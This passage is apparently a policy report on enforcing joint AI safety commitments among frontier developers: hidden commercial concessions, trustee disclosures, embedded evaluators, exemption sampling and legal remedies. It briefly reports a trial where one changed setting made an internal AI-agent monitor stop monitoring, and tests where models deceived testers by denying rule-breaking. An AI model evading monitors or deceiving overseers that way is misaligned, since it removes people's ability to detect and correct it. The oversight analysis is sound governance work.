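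The clause makes honest discounts equally expensive. If a new developer asked for a lower price to get started, the provider would say it can't afford to give one, and all four existing customers might go on paying $3. This is the same equal treatment as the Sugar Institute's, but reached through separate contracts. The clause also needs an auditor, since customers can't claim a price they don't know about, and someone has to decide whether a seven-year contract is comparable with a six-month one. A provider could evade the clause by leaving the price unchanged and overpaying for the developer's shares.

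In a safety commitment, the clause may not address the right problem. If the half-price hours expire before a slowdown ends, extending the offer to all four developers gives each of them a reason to break its promise. In a contract for access to a model, a similar clause would entitle every customer to any safeguard waiver that one customer received. Directly banning benefits that depend on a breach would be more effective and would still allow ordinary discounts.

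### When to file

A signatory should file its existing contracts when it joins, because some will contain deadlines set without the commitment in mind. It should file new contracts before signing them. In the earlier invented example, the secret subsidy halved the longest detection lag at which a signatory does better by complying, to nine months, so an annual filing could come too late.

A duty to file every contract would give the trustee too much to read. Signatories could limit it to agreements above a set value, any agreement with a deadline or target during the commitment period, and every safeguard exemption, whatever its value. The filing should cover subsidiaries and related agreements between the same parties, so that nobody can hide a benefit by moving it from a compute contract into a loan.

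### A sample disclosure

In this invented deal, a cloud provider offers a developer $80 million in compute credits. The developer has made two joint commitments, one on training and one on hacking safeguards. The provider runs systems for hospitals, and its security staff want to test them with a less restricted model. The developer files the draft with the trustee on 4 January 2027, two weeks before it plans to sign.

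| Item | Filed with the trustee | Published after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The developer and the provider, by name | The developer and "a compute supplier" |
| Commitments affected | No training run above an agreed size before 1 July 2027; a filter on advanced hacking requests for everyone except vetted defenders of essential services, for up to 90 days each | The same |
| Kind of benefit | Compute credits for the developer; less restricted access for the provider | The same |
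| Value band of the credits | $10–50 million if the developer keeps the training commitment; $50–250 million if it breaks it; calculation attached | Nothing |
| Conditions | Credits expire on 31 May 2027; no release or revenue target | Whether any benefit depends on a breach |
| Exemption | Twelve named staff may use the model without the hacking filter, on systems the provider runs; the developer reviews the records daily | One vetted organisation, 12 users, defensive testing |
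| Approver | Finance chief for the credits, head of safety for the exemption, both named; neither earns a bonus from the deal | Job titles |
| Start and expiry of the exemption | Starts on 1 February 2027; ends automatically after 30 April 2027 | The same |
| Other agreements | None, as both companies confirm in signed statements | That both companies have signed such statements |

The other signatories receive the published version and nothing more, apart from the trustee's regular report on compliance.

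The attached calculation shows that the developer's permitted work would use $35 million of credits by 31 May. The developer could use the remaining $45 million only by starting a forbidden training run, so the draft rewards a breach. Once the trustee points this out, the companies move the expiry date to 31 December. The developer can now wait until July and still use all $80 million, and it is accurate to say in the public notice that no benefit depends on a breach.

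The credits may still make waiting cheaper for this developer than for its rivals. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the signatories agreed to bear equal costs, which the text of their commitment should settle. The exemption needs no change, because it fits the published exception and lasts 89 days. If a side letter turned up later, the signed statements would show that both companies had denied it existed, and the trustee would not have to prove either company's intent.

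## Setting up outside monitoring and responding to a breach

In the hypothetical example, the disclosure of $80 million in compute credits worked because the developer filed an honest draft. A developer with something to hide might file nothing, so someone outside the company has to be able to look for what was not disclosed.

### What a monitor has to see

Most evidence of a hidden concession is in records, so a monitor who tests only models will usually miss it. For example, a model's answers don't depend on whether its chips cost $3 or $1.50 an hour.

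| Record | What it can reveal | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and side letters, including those of subsidiaries | Waivers, deadlines, benefits that depend on a breach | The counterparty's copies |
| Exemption log | Who has fewer safeguards, who approved it and when it ends | Permissions set on the developer's servers |
| Invoices, credits and refunds | The effective price and any expiry dates | Payments that actually went through |
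| Loan and investment terms | Milestones, default conditions, forgiven shortfalls | Cash received and board minutes |
| Compute records | Training runs that were too large or too early | The supplier's bills |
| Models | Safeguards missing for one customer | The same tests on ordinary accounts |

Compute records and models can show that a developer has broken its promise, but only after the forbidden run has started. The other records can show why a developer might break its promise, often months earlier. For example, a monitor who reads a cloud contract in January can warn that the credits will expire before a slowdown ends.

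### Which monitors can see commercial terms

| Monitor | What it normally examines | Can it see commercial terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The records and controls named in its engagement | Yes, if the engagement includes contracts |
| Embedded evaluator | Models, internal systems, safety documents and staff | Not under the access described so far, though an agreement could add it |
| Rival developer | The other company's released models | No |
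| Technical verification | What chips are doing | No |

A company's financial auditor already reads its large contracts, but only to check the accounts, so it has no reason to compare a contract's expiry date with a safety promise. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but those auditors will assess controls on models, and the accord doesn't give them access to commercial agreements.

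Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models and a motive to find faults. Mint, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this. Each would access the other's commercial models through an ordinary software connection and keep none of the data. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests. Those tests used simulated situations, according to VentureBeat.

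Rival developers that test each other's models could find a weak safeguard that affects every customer. They would probably miss a safeguard waived for one customer, because each would be testing from its own account. If neither company can keep its results, they will also struggle to tell whether a model's behaviour has changed since the last test. Letting rivals read each other's contracts would reveal these waivers, but it would risk price collusion.

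Technical verification checks how developers use compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, for instance by rerunning part of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Suppose a developer has bought 100 million chip-hours and a forbidden run would take 20 million. Inspectors would have to verify the use of more than 80 million to rule out such a run.

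This works only for chips that the inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. It proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The first three still need substantial research, while whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart also judged that most methods were years from use, although inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately.

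Both reports assume that the cheating party is a government with large resources. A company would find it harder to hide a data centre, so simpler checks might be enough. But even perfect knowledge of what the chips did would not reveal a secret promise to provide more chips if a slowdown collapsed. Of the six layers, only the three that rely on people could detect such a promise.

### The proposals for embedded assessment

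*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to give a specific reason. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee and then to the board. The paper also proposes eventually adding a government body for cases where the company's own oversight had failed.

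They base this partly on two short trials. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and stop monitoring it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In the other trial, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days as part of the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

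These trials are good evidence that someone inside a company can find technical faults that an outsider would miss, but weak evidence about hidden concessions, because neither tested for them. The proposal would also need to change before an evaluator could find a hidden concession. Risk assessors and alignment researchers don't normally negotiate cloud contracts, so an evaluator with the same access may not see any. Charnock and colleagues' list of documents that evaluators could request includes incident reports, safety cases and board minutes, but not commercial contracts. Board minutes might mention a very large deal, but probably not a side letter.

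Exceptions to disclosure could also keep a concession hidden. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, calls for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers or other third parties. A developer could argue that this exception covers a customer's side letter. Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, would let a developer remove commercially sensitive information from a public report.

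An agreement could solve this by stating that the exception for customers' data doesn't cover the developer's terms with those customers. The evaluator could then read every contract whose benefits depend on training, a release or a safeguard, and leave the price out of its report. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could later check compliance with pacing commitments, which would be a natural time to add this clause.

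### What OpenAI's assessors may do

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects which employees it may speak to |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
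| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes giving assessors access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and the relevant staff. The list omits contracts with customers or suppliers. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but notes that Altman had promised more in September.

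Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list.

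Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters more for hidden concessions than for technical tests, because an evaluator can rerun a test without anyone's help but may learn of an unwritten promise only from the person who heard it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a real protection because readers would at least know that information is missing.

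Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Different tasks justify some differences in access, but they don't obviously justify different rights to publish. A standard contract would make it easier to see when one assessor had accepted worse terms than the rest.

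### The negotiations over publication

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. In public, however, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

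The account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person told Reuters that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The companies were also discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar an evaluator from working inside two developers at once.

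Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It removes confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

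These replies narrow the dispute but don't settle it. A developer without the power to approve a whole report could still hide a side letter if it can cut the one sentence that describes it. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and most commercial terms are confidential. Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators gives a new firm a reason to avoid offending Anthropic while earning its trust.

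Four developers gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and approved which parts of that information METR could disclose. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developers had no right to approve the report as a whole. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell what kind of information is missing from a given page.

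Developers have a good reason to ask for some delay before evaluators publish their findings, because publishing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. Disclosing a discount that rewards a breach doesn't create the same danger, so a contract should allow much less time before an evaluator reports one.

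### When the evaluator's own terms are a concession

Permission to publish can be a hidden concession to an evaluator, just as a secret bonus or a promise of later work can.

Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 for an assessment and hopes for a second contract worth $1.5 million in profit. It thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of getting that contract if its report is mild, and a 50 per cent chance if the report is severe. A severe report would then cost it $600,000 on average, which is more than its current fee. The evaluator can work this out for itself, so the developer doesn't need to offer a bribe.

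Access can have the same effect on a nonprofit that takes no money. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing after their edits. But they also said that, when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They may have been right to do so, but their statement shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even when nobody has offered it anything.

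Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute, though OpenAI also provides equipment and workspace. The two plan to follow this six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. The arrangement is public and sensible for a first attempt, but it lets OpenAI see the first results before deciding how much access to give Transluce next. Free compute would become a concession if an evaluator could secretly keep the surplus for its own research.

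A developer could also try to buy an evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Nothing suggests that this affected an assessment. But an evaluator in such talks should disclose them, because its owners could gain far more from a sale than from any fee.

These contract terms deal with the main pressures:

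| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A fixed fee, due whatever the findings, from a fund that all signatories pay into | A reward for a favourable report |
| A multi-year engagement that the developer can't end because of a finding | A mild report written to win the next contract |
| Disclosure of every other benefit, including compute, job offers and takeover talks | Payment in another form |
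| A waiting period before evaluators join the developer or a rival | A well-paid job as a reward, and the transfer of secrets |
| A closed list of grounds for redaction, with a deadline | The removal of a finding because it is embarrassing |
| The right to report refused access and redactions that matter | Gaps that readers don't know about |
| Direct access to the board and the independent trustee | A manager who sits on bad news |
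| A promise not to sue over work done in good faith | Legal threats |

Several of these have precedents. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out pay that depends on findings and any other significant business with the developer. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take concerns directly to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues note that US law bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from paid work at a bank they have supervised. They also suggest rotating evaluators between assessments, though few people are qualified.

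An exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the assessment would undo much of this protection. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part. In a joint commitment, though, the trustee should at least receive the unpublished findings. Otherwise, the company with the worst result could leave before anyone heard about it.

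### How many exemptions to check

A large developer may have granted hundreds of safeguard exemptions, too many for a monitor to investigate closely. Suppose it lists 200, of which 5 are improper, and the monitor chooses 30 at random. The chance of missing all five is

(170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197) × (166/196) = 0.44.

The first fraction is the chance that one improper exemption is among the 170 the monitor leaves unread, and each later fraction is the chance that another is also among them. The monitor therefore has a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 90, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

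| Improper exemptions among 200 | Sample of 30 finds at least one | Sample of 90 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 28% | 70% |
| 5 | 56% | 95% |
| 10 | 81% | Over 99% |

A clean sample of 90 is therefore good evidence against five improper exemptions but poor evidence against one, and a single waiver may be the one that matters. In the earlier invented example, a developer did better by complying if the chance of detection was at least 11 per cent a quarter, or 28 per cent once it had a secret subsidy. A quarterly sample of 30 has a 15 per cent chance of including a particular waiver, which is enough to make complying the better choice only if the developer has no subsidy.

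These figures assume that the monitor recognises every improper exemption it reads. If it recognises only four out of five, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 90 falls from 95 to 89 per cent. The monitor should also choose the sample itself, after the developer has handed over a final list. Otherwise the developer could alter the files it knows the monitor will read.

Some exemptions deserve review even if a random sample would miss them. Suppose the monitor reads all 40 that sales staff approved or that have no expiry date, then draws 50 at random from the remaining 160, which takes as much reading as the sample of 90. The monitor is certain to read any of the five that are among the 40, and if none are, it still has an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one.

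### Checking that the list is complete

Neither sample can find an exemption that the developer left off the list. To look for one, the monitor has to start from some other record and work back to the list:

- Every account on the developer's servers that runs without a standard filter should match an entry in the exemption log.
- Every large payment or credit should match a contract, and any gap in the contract numbers needs an explanation.
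- Major suppliers and customers should send the monitor a list of all their agreements with the developer, including side letters, without passing it through the developer.
- The compute on suppliers' bills should equal the compute in the developer's own records.
- The people who negotiated the largest deals should confirm in writing, and in a private interview, that they made no other promises.

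The monitor can also use the results to estimate roughly how many accounts the developer's list omits. Suppose the monitor finds 60 unfiltered accounts by searching the servers at random, and 54 of them are on the developer's list of 200. The list seems to cover about 90 per cent of such accounts, which suggests a total of about 222. The six missing accounts need an explanation before anyone worries about the estimate.

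Such an estimate is too low if the developer hides the same accounts from both records, for example by running a separate copy of the model in a customer's own data centre. The supplier's bills and the customer's confirmation might still reveal the copy. If both companies lie and no insider reports it, the monitor will probably miss it.

A developer can provide incomplete records without being dishonest. Although OpenAI was cooperating during the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

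### The legal routes

| Law | What it covers | When it applies | Does it reach commercial terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Statements that deceive consumers | Now | Yes, as evidence that a public promise was false |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework and an independent audit | The audit is annual, for large frontier developers | Only if a term affects compliance |
| California SB 53 | A published framework, incident reports and false statements about compliance | Since 1 January 2026 | It contains no general duty to file contracts |
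| New York RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | It contains no general duty to file contracts |
| EU AI Act | Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Whistleblower laws | Retaliation against people who report certain wrongs | Now, with different conditions in each law | Only if the report concerns a wrong that the law covers |

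Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A developer that promises to filter every customer's requests but secretly sells an unfiltered model has arguably made such a claim. A secret compute discount is a harder case, because the developer may have told consumers nothing about its costs and mainly misled its rivals. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek penalties if the company then violates it.

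States can also sue. California filed a case against OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Commercial contracts could become public in such a case if they help explain why a company took a risk.

The state AI laws depend heavily on what a developer has written in its own framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section of the act that sets out the framework duty. An auditor could report an undisclosed waiver of a safeguard in the framework. A cheap loan that rewarded an early release would probably fall outside the audit unless the framework covered such incentives. Signatories could widen the audit by copying their joint promises into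 their frameworks.

California also requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act, which is little compared with the $60 million profit from the software company's waiver in the earlier invented case. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, but a hidden concession may exist for years without causing one.

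The European Commission has the broadest power to demand information. It can require documents and anything else it needs to assess whether the supplier of a general-purpose model is complying with the AI Act. It can fine a supplier up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission could reasonably ask to see a contract that removed a safeguard the supplier relied on to control a serious risk. It would find it harder to justify a general search for discounts, because the act doesn't regulate prices or enforce private promises to slow down.

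Whistleblower laws may also fail to protect people who report a hidden concession. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but the people who know about a side letter are more likely to work in sales, finance or law. California's general employment law protects them if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and a federal statute lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer for that purpose. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But breaking a voluntary commitment may not violate any law, so signatories should promise in their employment and supply contracts not to punish anyone who reports a suspected concession to the trustee.

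### A graded response

Suppose the trustee discovers an unfiltered account that is missing from the exemption log. If it tells every signatory at once, they may assume the worst and abandon the commitment. The trustee could instead follow these steps, with deadlines fixed in advance:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Private query | The developer has five working days to explain, and it suspends the disputed exemption in the meantime |
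| Correction | If there was a mistake, the developer ends the arrangement and gives up the benefit |
| Independent finding | If the developer disagrees or doesn't answer, three people with no ties to any signatory decide within 30 days |
| Publication | The trustee names the developer and the promise it broke, but leaves out prices |
| Suspension of benefits | The developer loses its vote and its deposit until it complies |
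| Referral to a regulator | The trustee sends the evidence to an authority that may have power to act |

Severe cases should get a faster response. For example, if a waiver could help someone build a biological weapon, the trustee shouldn't wait 30 days before calling the authorities.

The query will often settle the matter. The developer might show that its own testers use the account, so the other signatories would never have a reason to race. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter raised the necessary detection rate from 11 to 21 per cent. If private queries cleared up nine out of ten false alarms, the quarterly chance of one threatening the agreement would fall to 0.5 per cent, and the necessary detection rate would fall to about 12 per cent. With the secret subsidy, the necessary rate would fall from 45 to about 30 per cent.

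A mild first step can also encourage cheating. In the same example, the subsidised developer earned an extra $100 million each quarter by breaching its commitment. If it only had to stop when caught, it would lose nothing by trying. The correction therefore has to include giving up what the developer gained, and a second offence should go directly to an independent finding. The trustee should also include corrected cases, without names, in its regular reports, so that signatories can see whether mistakes are becoming suspiciously common.

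Suspension should remove only benefits that the agreement created. Cutting a developer off from warnings about attacks would endanger its users, and rivals that jointly refused to deal with it could face an antitrust claim. A deposit is safer and more effective because a developer caught breaching the agreement would lose it, a one-off cost like the $200 million in the earlier example. A company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion might need a much larger deposit to face the same pressure.

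All of this depends on the developer staying in the agreement and answering questions. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate can count as a violation, as it can in nuclear inspections. A developer then couldn't avoid a finding by withholding its records, but that wouldn't force it to hand them over. The trustee could sue for the records under its contract, but a court might refuse to enforce that contract if it considered the underlying slowdown an illegal restraint on competition. A regulator might not be able to help either, because a secret discount that rewards breaking a voluntary promise may not violate any law the regulator can apply.
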